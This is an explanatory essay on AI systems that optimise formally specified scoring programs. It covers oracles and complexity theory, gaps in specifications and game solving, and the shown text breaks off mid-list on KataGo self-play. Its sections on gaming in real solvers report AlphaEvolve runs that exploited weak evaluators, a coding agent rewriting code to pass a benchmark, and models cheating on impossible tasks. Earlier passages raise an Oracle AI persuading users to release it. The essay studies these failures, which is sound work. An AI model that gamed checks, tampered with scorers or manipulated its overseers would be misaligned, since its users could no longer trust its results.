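# AI systems that solve formally specified problems, and what follows when anyone can use them

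## What a formal problem solver is

A formal problem solver is an AI system that takes a precisely stated problem and returns the best answer it can find. The user states the problem by writing a program that scores candidate answers, and the solver searches for the one with the highest score. It takes no instructions in ordinary language and does nothing beyond returning an answer. Chess engines and automatic theorem provers each do this for one kind of problem. A solver that did it for every kind could outdo any scientist at whatever its user could write down as a program, but it would be no help with anything else. People who study AI risk are interested in such a solver because a machine that only returns answers looks safer than one that acts, but its answers still serve whoever writes the scoring program.

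*Asking Precise Questions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. It starts from an Isaac Asimov story in which machines do all the technical thinking and people need only find the right questions. In the thought experiment, we have a box "as smart as a million Einsteins", who cooperate for a century on each question but can solve only precisely specified problems. We can't ask the box to analyse the result of an experiment, but we can ask for the settings of ten parameters that best explain the data, or for a short program that predicts the data. Similarly, we can ask for a program that beats one particular Go program, even with a nine-stone handicap, but not for a program that plays Go well.

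A usable question needs an exact meaning and a scoring program that stops in reasonable time. Playing Go "well" is a matter of judgement, but a computer can detect a win against a named opponent by playing the game out. Perfect play in Go is a precise concept, as a commenter objected, but a program checking a candidate for it would have to follow every line that an opponent might choose, and would never finish.

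The post's author asked what a person would do with a single question, and then with unlimited access, and doubted that one question would yield anything earth-shattering. Another participant pointed out that a million questions can be combined into one if the scoring program adds up a million separate scores, so the limit only rules out follow-up questions. That is still a large loss, because an answer can help its reader state the next problem. One commenter recalled a Robert Sheckley story whose moral is that anyone who knows exactly what to ask already has most of the answer. Someone disputed the moral in a reply, guessing that precise answers will at some point widen the range of things people can describe precisely, but nobody in the thread had more than a hunch about this.

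### The scoring program and the size of the search

The scoring program, U, takes a string x of bits (0s and 1s) and returns a number U(x). The solver must return the x for which U(x) is highest. The string can represent any design, proof or program that a computer can store, since computers already store these as bits.

In the request for ten parameters, suppose each parameter can take one of 1,024 values. Each then needs ten bits, so a complete candidate x is 100 bits long. U runs the user's model with the settings in x and returns the negative of the sum of squared errors between the model's predictions and the data, so the best fit is the x with the highest score. The task is a search problem if the user would accept any x whose score exceeds some threshold, and an optimisation problem if only the highest-scoring x will do.

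The obvious method is brute force, which means trying every candidate and keeping the best. It always works in principle, but each extra bit in the answer doubles the work. A 100-bit answer has 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The table compares brute force, on a computer that scores a billion candidates a second, with an idealised box that only answers yes-or-no questions about the problem.

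| Length of the answer | Candidates | Time to try them all | Yes-or-no questions to the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second | about 20 |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes | about 40 |
| 60 bits | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years | about 60 |
| 80 bits | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years | about 80 |
| 100 bits | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years | about 100 |

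The two counts measure different things. An evaluation uses a known amount of electricity, whereas the resources needed to answer a question depend on the box, and in the thought experiment they are zero. The comparison shows how much of the work is done inside the box in the thought experiment.

### P, NP and the oracles of complexity theory

Quanta Magazine's *Why Computer Scientists Consult Oracles* explains that computational complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are, sorts problems into classes. P holds the problems that are easy to solve, and NP holds those whose solutions are easy to check. "Easy" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube, instead of doubling with each added bit. Strictly, the problems in NP are yes-or-no questions for which someone who has a solution can quickly confirm a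 "yes". "Do any settings of the ten parameters score at least −5?" is such a question, provided that U runs quickly. Running U once on the settings confirms a "yes", but finding those settings may take the 40 trillion years.

The P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem that is easy to check is also easy to solve, has been open for over 50 years. Most theorists suspect the answer is no. If it is yes, an ordinary computer with the right algorithm could do the box's work for any scoring program that runs quickly, and much of modern encryption would fail.

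An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers one type of question instantly and correctly, without showing how. Theorists use oracles to study what would follow if computers could answer certain questions instantly. Since the mid-1970s they have known of oracles that would make P equal to NP if every computer could consult them, and of others that would make the two provably different. Diagonalisation, an early method of proof in the field, gives the same result whichever oracle the computers share, so it cannot settle whether P equals NP. Theorists have good reason to suspect that no fast and perfect solver can exist, but this remains unproved. Oracles have also had practical uses. According to Quanta Magazine, a result about an oracle inspired Peter Shor's fast quantum algorithm of 1994 for factoring large numbers.

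An oracle for the satisfiability problem, SAT, could answer every question in NP. SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true, and a computer can quickly translate any NP question into a SAT question. For this reason, one commenter on *Asking Precise Questions* would have used the single question to request a fast algorithm for SAT if P equals NP, and otherwise a small, fast program that finds short formal proofs of important theorems. The reply was that such a request could at best produce a much weaker copy of the box the user already has.

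### Why "yes" and "no" are nearly enough

A device that only says whether a solution exists is almost as useful as one that produces the solution, because its answers can be used to recover the solution one bit at a time. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (paulfchristiano, 2010) calls this a "standard trick".

Suppose that solutions are four bits long and the oracle has confirmed that one exists. We first ask whether any solution begins with 0. If the oracle answers "no", every solution begins with 1. We then ask whether any begins with 10, and suppose the answer is "yes". Next we ask about 100, and if the answer is "no", the first three bits must be 101. A last question, about 1010, settles the fourth bit. Four questions are enough to find one string out of sixteen, and a hundred would be enough to find one out of 1.3 × 10³⁰. This works because "is there a solution that begins with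 101?" is itself an NP question, since checking a candidate's opening bits adds almost no work to checking the candidate.

Optimisation needs one more stage. The user first asks whether any candidate scores above the middle of the possible range, then repeats the question for whichever half contains the best score. If the score can take a billion values, the user needs 30 questions to find the highest score that any candidate reaches, and 100 more to find a candidate that reaches it. Halving also works when the length of the answer is unknown. In the discussion under paulfchristiano's post, a commenter counted about n questions to find the length of a proof and another n to read its bits, compared with 2ⁿ candidates for brute force; paulfchristiano replied that halving finds the length in far fewer questions. If the proof has at most 16 million bits, 24 questions are enough to find its length.

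*The NP genie*, by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, describes a looser version of this oracle. The genie can answer a question only by pointing to ordinary evidence that any competent person could check without trusting the genie, and its failure to produce any is also informative. A genie that only called out "hotter" or "colder" during the search would be roughly equivalent, because of binary search, the halving procedure just described. Aaronson's genie relies on people to check the evidence, and one of his readers objected that they do this badly, since the plans that would solve climate change are not the same set as the plans that sound good to humans. A formal solver replaces the human judge with a program, so a plan can't pass just by sounding good, but the user has to write that program.

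### Tools, question-answerers and agents

Writers on AI safety use "oracle" differently from complexity theorists, and in more than one way. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) separated two senses. A domain-specific oracle is a component that a larger system, or a person, queries for one kind of task. Their example is the computer algebra system, software such as Mathematica that differentiates, integrates and solves equations symbolically. One of the earliest, Martinus Veltman's *Schoonschip*, did calculations in quantum field theory. An Oracle AI is a superintelligent system that only answers questions, so it affects the world only through the people who use its answers.

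Sarma and Hay cite Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg's worry that an Oracle AI might persuade its users to give it power or release it. A computer algebra system can't persuade anyone. Its flaws do little harm while it is used only in its own field, but they might matter if it became part of a more capable system, which could exploit them to pass off answers that nobody can verify.

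A formal solver takes an exact query and returns an exact result, as a computer algebra system does, but it has the range of an Oracle AI because it covers every field in which someone can write a scoring program. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, allows for this combination when it defines an oracle as an AI meant only to answer questions, "possibly from some restricted question set".

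Sarma and Hay list restricting an Oracle AI to "yes" and "no" answers as one of several safeguards. With the bit-by-bit trick, a user with a formal question can still extract a 100-bit answer in about a hundred exchanges instead of one, so the restriction is a weak limit on what people can get out of the machine. It may still do some good against persuasion, since a one-word answer leaves little room for argument.

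A formal solver differs from an agent, which chooses and carries out actions in the world to pursue an objective. The solver has an objective only in a limited sense, since it searches for a string of bits that scores high on the function U and stops when it returns one. This doesn't require it to have any preference about what the user does next. However, the user can ask for a string that is a program that acts, or run the solver in a loop that repeatedly asks for the next action, so the solver remains distinct from an agent only as long as people don't use it in these ways.

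### Perfect solvers and structure-dependent solvers

The box described so far is a *perfect solver*, which finds the best answer to every formally stated problem with little computation, whether or not the problem contains any pattern to exploit. No known system comes near this. Real AI systems are *structure-dependent solvers*. They do well on problems with patterns they can learn or reason about, and otherwise have to try candidate answers.

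A combination lock shows the difference. Suppose the answer is a secret string of 100 bits, and U returns 1 for that string and 0 for every other. For a solver that can only run U, each failure rules out just one candidate, so it will try half of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings on average, however intelligent it is. If U instead returns the number of correct bits, the solver can start with all zeros, flip one bit at a time and keep each flip that raises the score. It will find the secret after at most 101 evaluations. This very simple method works because the score shows whether each flip brought the string closer to the secret, like the "hotter" and "colder" hints from Aaronson's genie.

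A solver may read the text of U as well as run it. If the text contains the secret, reading is enough. If it contains only a scrambled version, as in a well-built password system, the solver has to undo the scrambling. A perfect solver could do this. Whether a structure-dependent solver could is an open question for each scrambling method, and the security of computer systems depends on the answer usually being "no".

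Most problems that people care about lie somewhere between the two locks. A slightly altered bridge is usually about as strong as the original, and new proofs tend to borrow steps from old ones, so experience with past solutions helps. One commenter on *Asking Precise Questions* thought the box was unlikely ever to exist, and expected powerful forecasters instead, trained on huge amounts of data to predict the next symbol in a stream. That is a fair description of the language models behind many of today's solvers. These models learn the regularities in their training data, which cover a good deal but not everything.

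The box as the post describes it is not a perfect solver either. If each of the million Einsteins had a computer that scored a billion candidates a second, and they all worked for a century, they would get through about 3 × 10²⁴ candidates, or one in 400,000 of the strings that a 100-bit lock allows. To do better, they would have to notice something about the problem. The thread under the post mixes the two kinds of machine. The participant who asks for a fast SAT algorithm treats the box as a near-magical optimiser. Another argues that a box which does a million years of human work in a minute should bring whatever a million years of progress would bring, and that argument requires only a very able thinker. Conclusions about one kind of machine can't be assumed to hold for the other, and the same caution applies to evidence about real systems. A solver that can prove hard theorems or design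 an excellent bridge may still be unable to open a lock with no hints.

### What no solver can do

Some precise questions have no computable answer. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. If a program H could always do this correctly, someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and then does the opposite of H's answer, running for ever if the answer is that D stops and stopping if the answer is that it doesn't. H's answer about D is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

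Even a simple-looking request can be undecidable. A commenter on *Asking Precise Questions* gave the example "find the shortest program that does this task". To be sure that a program is the shortest, one must rule out every shorter one, and some of those may run forever without anyone being able to prove it. The commenter suggested limiting the resources. If the user asks for the shortest program that finishes within a million steps, a solver can in principle run each shorter candidate for a million steps and check whether it does the task. A request can also fail because no best answer exists. If U returns the length of x, there is always a longer x unless the user sets a maximum.

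Missing facts are a more ordinary obstacle. Aaronson would ask his genie where the wreck of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 is, and the genie is assumed to know. A formal solver has only the scoring program and whatever data come with it, so no amount of computation will let it locate the aircraft unless those data already determine the position. Another reader wanted winning lottery numbers, and someone objected that nobody can produce evidence in advance for the outcome of a random draw. In the thread on *Asking Precise Questions*, one participant proposed to write the best possible scale for quality of life and ask the box for the steps that would maximise it over a lifetime. Someone replied that the user would first have to describe precisely the life in question, the steps open to the person living it, and the scale.

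Even the ten-parameter fit has this problem. If two parameter settings explain the data equally well, a perfect solver can report that they are tied, but only a new experiment can distinguish between them.

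## Stating a problem and checking the answer

To use a formal solver, a person chooses the space of possible answers, writes a program to score them, and adds the constraints that every answer must meet. The scoring program and the constraints together form the *specification*. The user then runs the solver, checks the answer, and usually goes back to fix the problem statement.

To use AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, the user supplies a description of the problem in ordinary language, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve can't modify. A language model rewrites the program, the evaluation function scores each new version, and the model works from the better versions in the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Setting up a problem took them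 no more than a few hours on average.

The solver can't return anything outside the space of answers. If a user describes a shelf arm by the width and height of a solid bar, the search will never consider a hollow tube. The scoring program can enforce a constraint either by giving the lowest possible score to any candidate that breaks it or by subtracting a penalty that grows with the size of the breach. A perfect solver could work with either method, but a structure-dependent solver needs the hints that a graded penalty provides. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for cylinders that all touch one another, they scored the distances between cylinders instead of counting the touching cylinders and rejecting every illegal arrangement outright. The distances show how near a miss was, and using them made the search go faster and get further.

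### What counts as precise

Participants in the thread under *Asking Precise Questions* disagreed about what "precise" means. One proposed that a question is precise if someone can write it as the input to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Another added the practical condition that turning the question into a program mustn't involve an intractable step, such as simulating a person who hasn't been uploaded.

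A request for a program that plays Go well fails that condition, because scoring it would require something like a simulated Go master, which nobody can write. The program could be scored on wins against a named opponent instead, but that is a different request, because a program might win by exploiting a bug in the opponent's code and then lose to a beginner.

Translation raises the same difficulty. One commenter wanted Japanese translations of English books that score higher than a human expert's on METEOR, an automatic measure of translation quality. Someone replied with Douglas Hofstadter's sentence "this sentence would be difficult to translate into Japanese". A literal Japanese version is easy to produce but makes no sense. When Hofstadter's own book was translated into French, the translators replaced a similar sentence with a French one about being hard to translate into English.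 METEOR compares a translation with a reference version, so this solution would probably get a lower score unless the reference translator had the same idea.

### A shelf arm with a gap in its specification

Suppose a user wants the lightest shelf arm. The arm is a flat steel bar that sticks out 1 m from the wall and carries 100 N, about the weight of 10 kg, at its tip. The stress in the steel must not exceed 100 MPa. An answer consists of the bar's width b and height h. The scoring program returns −b·h, since a bar of fixed length gets lighter as its cross-section shrinks.

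The bending moment is largest at the wall, where it is 100 N × 1 m = 100 N·m. For a rectangular bar of thickness b and height h, the stress there is 6 × 100/(b·h²), so a bar that just meets the limit has b·h² = 6 × 10⁻⁶ m³. Its cross-sectional area b·h is 6 × 10⁻⁶/h, which shrinks as h grows. At a height of 10 cm the bar is 0.6 mm thick. At 30 cm it is 0.07 mm thick, thinner than most paper, and weighs a third as much. The bar keeps getting lighter as it gets taller, so the problem has no best answer unless the user caps the height.

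The 30 cm arm meets the specification but would be useless, because a bar this tall and thin twists sideways and folds long before the steel reaches its stress limit. For a steel bar of this length, the standard formula gives a buckling load of about 8.3 × 10¹⁰ × h·b³ newtons, with b and h in metres. The 10 cm arm would fold under 1.8 N and the 30 cm arm under less than 0.01 N. The user can add a buckling constraint and run the solver again, but will then find another problem. Each row of the table keeps the constraints from the rows above it.

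| Constraint added | Height | Thickness | Cross-section | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress at most 100 MPa, height at most 30 cm | 30 cm | 0.07 mm | 20 mm² | Buckles under less than 0.01 N |
| Buckling load at least 100 N | 4.5 cm | 3.0 mm | 134 mm² | Tip sags 7.5 mm |
| Tip sags at most 5 mm | 5.2 cm | 2.9 mm | 148 mm² | A 10 N sideways push causes a stress of 142 MPa |
| A 10 N sideways push causes at most 100 MPa | 4.8 cm | 3.5 mm | 170 mm² | The arm's own weight, 13 N, takes the sag past 5 mm |

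The last arm is more than eight times as heavy as the first and looks like something a shop might sell. Its specification still has nothing about screws, rust, or whether anyone makes steel bar 3.5 mm thick. The formulas may also describe real steel inaccurately, which is a separate kind of error. An engineer would never have drawn the blade. To get from the first row to the last, the user had to notice each defect and know enough about shelves to turn it into an inequality.

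### Why stronger search makes gaps worse

A weak solver, or one that tried only the sizes in a hardware catalogue, would have missed the blade, and the gap in the specification would have done no harm. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines the opposite extreme, an "Outcome Pump" that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their mother is trapped inside. The pump doesn't take English, so the user enters a photograph of her and a function that rises with her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which gives a high score because she is now far from the centre. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The pump also has a Regret Button, and it almost always resets time if the user presses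 it. An outcome is therefore more likely to stand if the user can't press the button, and a burning beam crushes the user before they can.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that people judge plans by everything they value and don't even consider the ones they would find appalling. Patching the wish means writing down those judgements one at a time, and he concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains all of human morality. In May 2024 he added a note saying that the essay is about how much information human values contain, and doesn't claim that a superintelligent machine would fail to understand them. The distinction makes little difference for a formal solver, because it searches for whatever the specification rewards, however much it may know about people.

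The conclusion is too strong for most uses of a solver. The pump chooses among whole histories of the world and brings one about immediately, whereas the solver in the shelf example chooses among pairs of numbers, which a person can read before anyone cuts steel. A specification for a shelf arm can also be much smaller than one for human morality. The argument gets stronger as answers get longer and their effects become harder to foresee, as with a million-line program.

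Inspection can fail against a strong enough search. Stuart Armstrong argues this in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, where an AI shows people possible futures and the steps that would bring each one about. People judge these futures by criteria far simpler than the futures themselves. A *siren world* looks irresistible but hides something terrible. An evil AI could design one, but an unrestricted search will also find them, because they exist among the possibilities. *Marketing worlds* hide no deliberate evil but are the best at passing inspection, and a world optimised entirely for looking good is unlikely to be good. Adding checks only changes the criteria the search has to satisfy.

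The risk of getting a fake solution depends on how many candidates are searched. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in ten passes the check legitimately, one in ten million is a fake that passes by exploiting a flaw in the check, and the fakes score highest. If the search returns the highest-scoring candidate, a search through a thousand candidates will return a fake about once in ten thousand searches. A search through a hundred million will find about ten fakes and almost always return one of them. If the user instead took the first candidate that passed, the chance of a fake would be about one in a million.

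Armstrong recommends something like choosing at random among acceptable worlds instead of taking the best. He also suggests searching fewer worlds. A thousand random worlds would probably include no siren world and nothing very good either, but 25 well-chosen yes-or-no decisions would give about 33 million futures, all tied to choices that matter. One commenter objected that nobody has the computing power to search futures. Armstrong replied that the siren problem also arises when an AI simulates the consequences of a single choice and asks for approval. A more serious difficulty for formal solvers seems to be that accepting any answer above a threshold is safe only if the answer is chosen more or less at random from the acceptable ones, and a solver that reasons its way to the threshold doesn't choose at random.

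Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about incomplete objectives in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that mentions only J of them, where J is less than L. Increasing any attribute raises the person's utility but also uses more of a limited resource. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot increases the value of its objective indefinitely.

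If this process converges, every attribute that the objective omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could still lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resource to improve one that the objective includes. This isn't necessarily bad for the person, but the main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. The theorem assumes that, for any level of utility, a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Then, for any incomplete objective and any level of utility, the person ends up at or below that level if the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. Diminishing returns, with a few technical conditions, are enough to satisfy the assumption.

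Their example is a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four values, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose no value can fall below zero and the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. If it raises these two together and lowers the others together, utility climbs to 20, when all four values equal 5. But the system continues until the values are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is 14.1, lower than at the start. In the general model, the further the values are allowed to fall, the more utility can be lost.

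The result depends on omitted and stated attributes competing for the same resource, as resistance to buckling and lightness compete for steel, and on an objective that never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also relax the model. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, all gains on the objective are real gains. The user of the shelf solver could try this by requiring the 5 mm thickness of an arm that already works. The solver then returns a height of 3.5 cm, and the arm doesn't buckle until about 360 N, although the user never mentioned buckling. But it sags almost 10 mm, because keeping the thickness the same doesn't keep the stiffness the same. The two researchers acknowledge that it remains difficult to protect attributes nobody has listed.

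They also let the person replace the objective at regular intervals, which corresponds to the revision step of the procedure. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might ruin an attribute left out of the objective for a tiny gain before the person could react. The only safe course would then be to switch it off at once. But if the robot never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, the person can guarantee progress by naming the attributes that currently matter most each time, until the most important ones matter equally.

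*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a lower bound on how many bits a fixed objective must convey about what the user wants in order to be safe. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome. The second is 1/p, where p is a fully informed agent's best chance, averaged over the environments it might face, of bringing about any one particular outcome. Suppose that safety requires an average value of 0.5 and that pursuing an unrelated goal yields about 0.001. The first factor is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective must convey at least 4 billion bits.

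When the outcome is just the string the solver returns, the solver can produce any string, so p is 1 and the bound drops to 4 bits. The theorem is therefore more worrying for programs and plans that act in an uncertain world than for shelf arms. It also assumes that an agent learns nothing about one outcome's value from another's, but someone who rejects a 0.07 mm blade will surely reject a 0.08 mm one. Marklund and colleagues proved a version in which groups of similar outcomes share a value. They argue that the bound stays large because similar outcomes are about equally hard to reach. They also proved that, under a mild condition, even a crude objective can improve on uninformed behaviour if the search is weak enough.

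### Gaming in real solvers

*Specification gaming* means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the user wanted. In one test from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a language model acts as a customer-service agent that must send each customer a link for rating the conversation. A model that games the rating leaves out the link more often when the customer is rude.

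The fullest account of gaming by a solver is in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 11 mathematicians from American and European universities access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The participants chose their own research problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and created more than 2,300 experiments. The researchers logged every configuration and the resulting programs, followed the participants' discussions, and interviewed them after three or four weeks.

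They describe gaming as a frequent failure but give no rate. In one case, a program defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant, so the evaluation function measured the wrong thing. Another participant reported that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often "cheating". Before each launch, a language model checked the specification against a list of known tricks. It caught common loopholes, but others still turned up during the runs.

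The participants adapted by running short trials, looking at pictures of the results (since the programs could exceed a thousand lines), fixing the specification and starting again. One wanted to slice every edge of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes, or flat cuts, as possible. A score that only counted hyperplanes gave the search no guidance once it had found an easy solution. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges would have helped, but the participant warned that the 99% case is very different from the 100% case. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could explore incomplete solutions but would still rank complete ones higher.

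The study had few participants, and the people who built the interface also evaluated it. Other work finds the same behaviour in other settings. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), a language model proposes programs for graphics processors, and a simple loop keeps each one only if it beats the current program on a visible set of test sizes. The loop ends up favouring code that checks for those sizes, runs fast on them, and is slow or wrong on other sizes. Selection alone produces this, without any intent on the model's part. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) reports a more deliberate case from a limited audit, in which a coding agent worked out how the benchmark would test a program and changed the source code to suit.

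More capable systems seem to cheat more often. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding tasks altered so that a model can pass only by cheating. Leading models did so frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more often. We would expect this from the arguments about search, but because the tasks have no honest solution, the results provide little evidence of how often the same models cheat when one exists. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends treating every action that can raise the score as part of the task, whether or not the designer anticipated it. If an agent can access the scoring program, those actions include tampering with it.

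### What a check can establish

Running the scoring program again on the returned answer confirms only the score. A better check uses tests that were kept out of the search. The experiment in *Gaming Without an Attacker* withholds one configuration from the search and scores the final program on it once, after the search ends. A hidden test loses its value if the user keeps revising the specification until the answer passes, because the revisions then become part of the search.

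Tests can also miss faults between the points they examine. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited checks that tested a condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, at only finitely many points. For example, cos(20πx) equals 1 at every multiple of 0.1 and −1 halfway between them, so a check at those multiples would pass it even though it is negative half the time. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which also used AlphaEvolve, reports apparently perfect scores that came from weak tests or defects in the scoring system. Pictures of the results helped expose these problems.

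A claim that no better solution exists needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose a solver returns a round-trip delivery route of 1,040 km through a set of towns. Anyone can confirm the length by adding up the roads, but ruling out a shorter route requires a lower bound, a length that no route can beat. A round trip uses two roads at each town, so one simple bound is half the total length of the two shortest roads at every town. If this bound or a better one comes to 1,000 km, the solver's route is at most 4% longer than the shortest one. It may itself be the shortest, because the shortest route can be longer than the bound.

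A *certificate* is extra information that lets a user confirm a claim quickly. The route is a certificate that some route of 1,040 km exists, and the list of short roads is a certificate that no route is shorter than 1,000 km. The last shelf arm in the table also has a certificate, which shows that no lighter arm meets both limits. The limit on sag requires b·h³ to be at least 4 × 10⁻⁷, and the limit on sideways stress requires h·b² to be at least 6 × 10⁻⁷. Adding the exponents confirms that b·h equals (b·h³)^(1/5) × (h·b²)^(2/5), so the cross-section of any arm that meets both limits is at least (4 × 10⁻⁷)^(1/5) × (6 × 10⁻⁷)^(2/5), or 170 mm². The solver's arm has exactly that cross-section. The proof covers only solid rectangular bars, so a hollow tube might well be lighter.

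Such certificates aren't always available. Theorists don't know whether every true claim of the form "no route is shorter than this" has a short proof, and most suspect that some don't. Without one, a perfect solver could still answer "no" when the user asks for a route below 1,040 km, but the user would have to trust the answer.

Real solvers are one-sided in the same way. According to Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve finds good examples but doesn't prove bounds that hold for all possible examples. One of their problems asks for the largest constant C that makes a certain inequality true for every non-negative function. A single well-chosen function can show that C is at most some value, and the best function before their work gave 1.50992. Showing that C is at least some value requires an argument about all functions, which no collection of examples can provide. The best such argument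 before their work gave 1.28.

Even a complete proof of optimality covers only the specification as written. The certificate for the 170 mm² arm is correct, but the specification left out the arm's own weight, and with that weight included the arm sags too far. Similarly, when the answer is a formal proof, the statement it proves may not match the theorem the user had in mind.

### Can a solver help its users ask for more?

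*Asking Precise Questions* asks whether people could start from what they can describe now and work up to what they really want. But people often don't know what to formalise. According to another comment, nobody understands physical systems well enough to state the major problems of synthetic biology or nanotechnology exactly, or even knows which characteristics matter most.

The solver can write the scoring program. The user sorts a few hundred shelf designs into good and bad, then asks for the shortest program that reproduces the sorting. This is a precise request, like asking for a short program that predicts some data. The resulting program can score new designs, and the user never has to say what makes a shelf good.

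One obstacle, noted by a commenter on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, is that all the examples a person supplies share the physical circumstances of being supplied, so a learning program may pick up on those instead of the person's reasons. The other is that the search that follows will look for the highest-scoring design anywhere in the space, which will probably be far from all the designs the user sorted. The user can sort the new failures as well and repeat the process. The main disagreement is over whether this converges. Yudkowsky's list of patches has no visible end, while in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a user who can react quickly enough gets steady improvement.

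Experience with AlphaEvolve gives some support to the hopeful side. In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, participants treated the first specification as disposable and worked out what they wanted by looking at the results. Many began with a sentence or two, which a software assistant turned into a starting program and an evaluation function. One mathematician said that without this help they "would have never really gotten anywhere". However, the assistant was a language model that accepts ordinary English, and the box in the thought experiment can't accept it. The participants were also experts on their own problems, and Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a subject expert used it.

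*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) treats the lack of evaluators as a limit on the whole approach, which suits algorithms, proofs and code because programs can judge answers in those fields. Repeated revision can extend the approach to any field where people can recognise a bad answer, even if they couldn't have described it beforehand. A mathematician can spot a faulty construction in a picture within minutes, but someone who asked for the best plan for a lifetime, as one participant in the thread proposed, might need decades to find out what the scoring program had left out.

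## Games, where such solvers are already common

The rules of a board game are already a formal specification. They define which moves are legal and who wins, so a short program can score any finished game without human judgement. They are also complete, unlike the specification given to the shelf solver, which left out buckling. Games cost almost nothing to repeat, so a program can practise as much as its owner can afford. Chess engines that run on an ordinary phone have been stronger than the world champion for more than a decade. Go players have had free programs of that standard since about 2017, and poker players can buy solvers for a few hundred dollars.

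### Solving a game

All these programs play better than people, but still not perfectly. *Solving* a game means proving the result when neither side makes a mistake. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues distinguish three levels of solution in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007). An ultra-weak solution gives only the result. For Hex on large boards, for example, theorists know that the first player can win but not how. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures the result from the starting position, and a strong solution gives one for every position that can arise.

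The checkers program Chinook was stronger than every human player by 1996, but perfect play took until 2007, when its developers proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They first worked backwards from the end of the game and tabulated the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all. They then searched forwards from the opening until each line of play reached a position in the table. The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ of the game's 5 × 10²⁰ positions, or one in five million.

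The search could skip so much because a proof that White can't lose must consider every move Black might make, but only one good reply to each. If each player has about b moves to choose from and the game lasts d moves, there are b^d possible games, and in the best case the proof needs only about b^(d/2) of them. For Othello, with about ten choices at each of 58 moves, this cuts 10⁵⁸ games to 10²⁹. Many games pass through the same positions, which reduces the work further.

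In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) claims to have weakly solved Othello and found that it, too, is a draw with perfect play. Takizawa used an existing program to guess the values of early positions, picked 2,587 whose values would together imply a draw, and confirmed every guess by solving about 1.5 billion later positions. The search covered 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. Takizawa concedes that the result only just meets the standard for a weak solution, since the perfect player still needs long searches in some positions. Takizawa also can't entirely rule out hardware faults. Neither this player nor the one for checkers is sure to punish a blunder, because the proofs only required each to guarantee at least a draw.

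Go is much further from a solution. A full board has 361 points. According to *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026), programs have solved the 5×5 board and most rectangles of up to 30 points, but nobody can reproduce the published values from public material. Exact search works on small parts of the full board. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines 83 full-board problems in which a program proved whether a group of stones survives. The answer to such a problem is a tree of moves and replies, which serves as a certificate.

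Solving a whole game is hard because a winning strategy has to contain a reply to everything the opponent might do, and the number of replies multiplies with every turn. A delivery route, by contrast, is a short certificate. Theorists study this difficulty by letting the board grow. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that no algorithm can determine the winner of every chess position on an n×n board in time limited by a fixed power of n. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go, under one common set of rules, in 1983. Both results hold even if P equals NP. Determining the winner is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder, so even the SAT oracle might be unable to play perfect chess on a large board.

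### How programs learn by self-play

Nobody can score a program for perfect play at Go, but anyone can score it for winning. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe how KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learns from games against itself:

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability and the player a chance of winning. Before training, these numbers are close to random.
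2. The program builds a tree of possible continuations. On each pass, or *visit*, it follows moves that the network favours or that have gone well so far, reaches a new position, and uses the network's estimate of that position to update the moves that led there.
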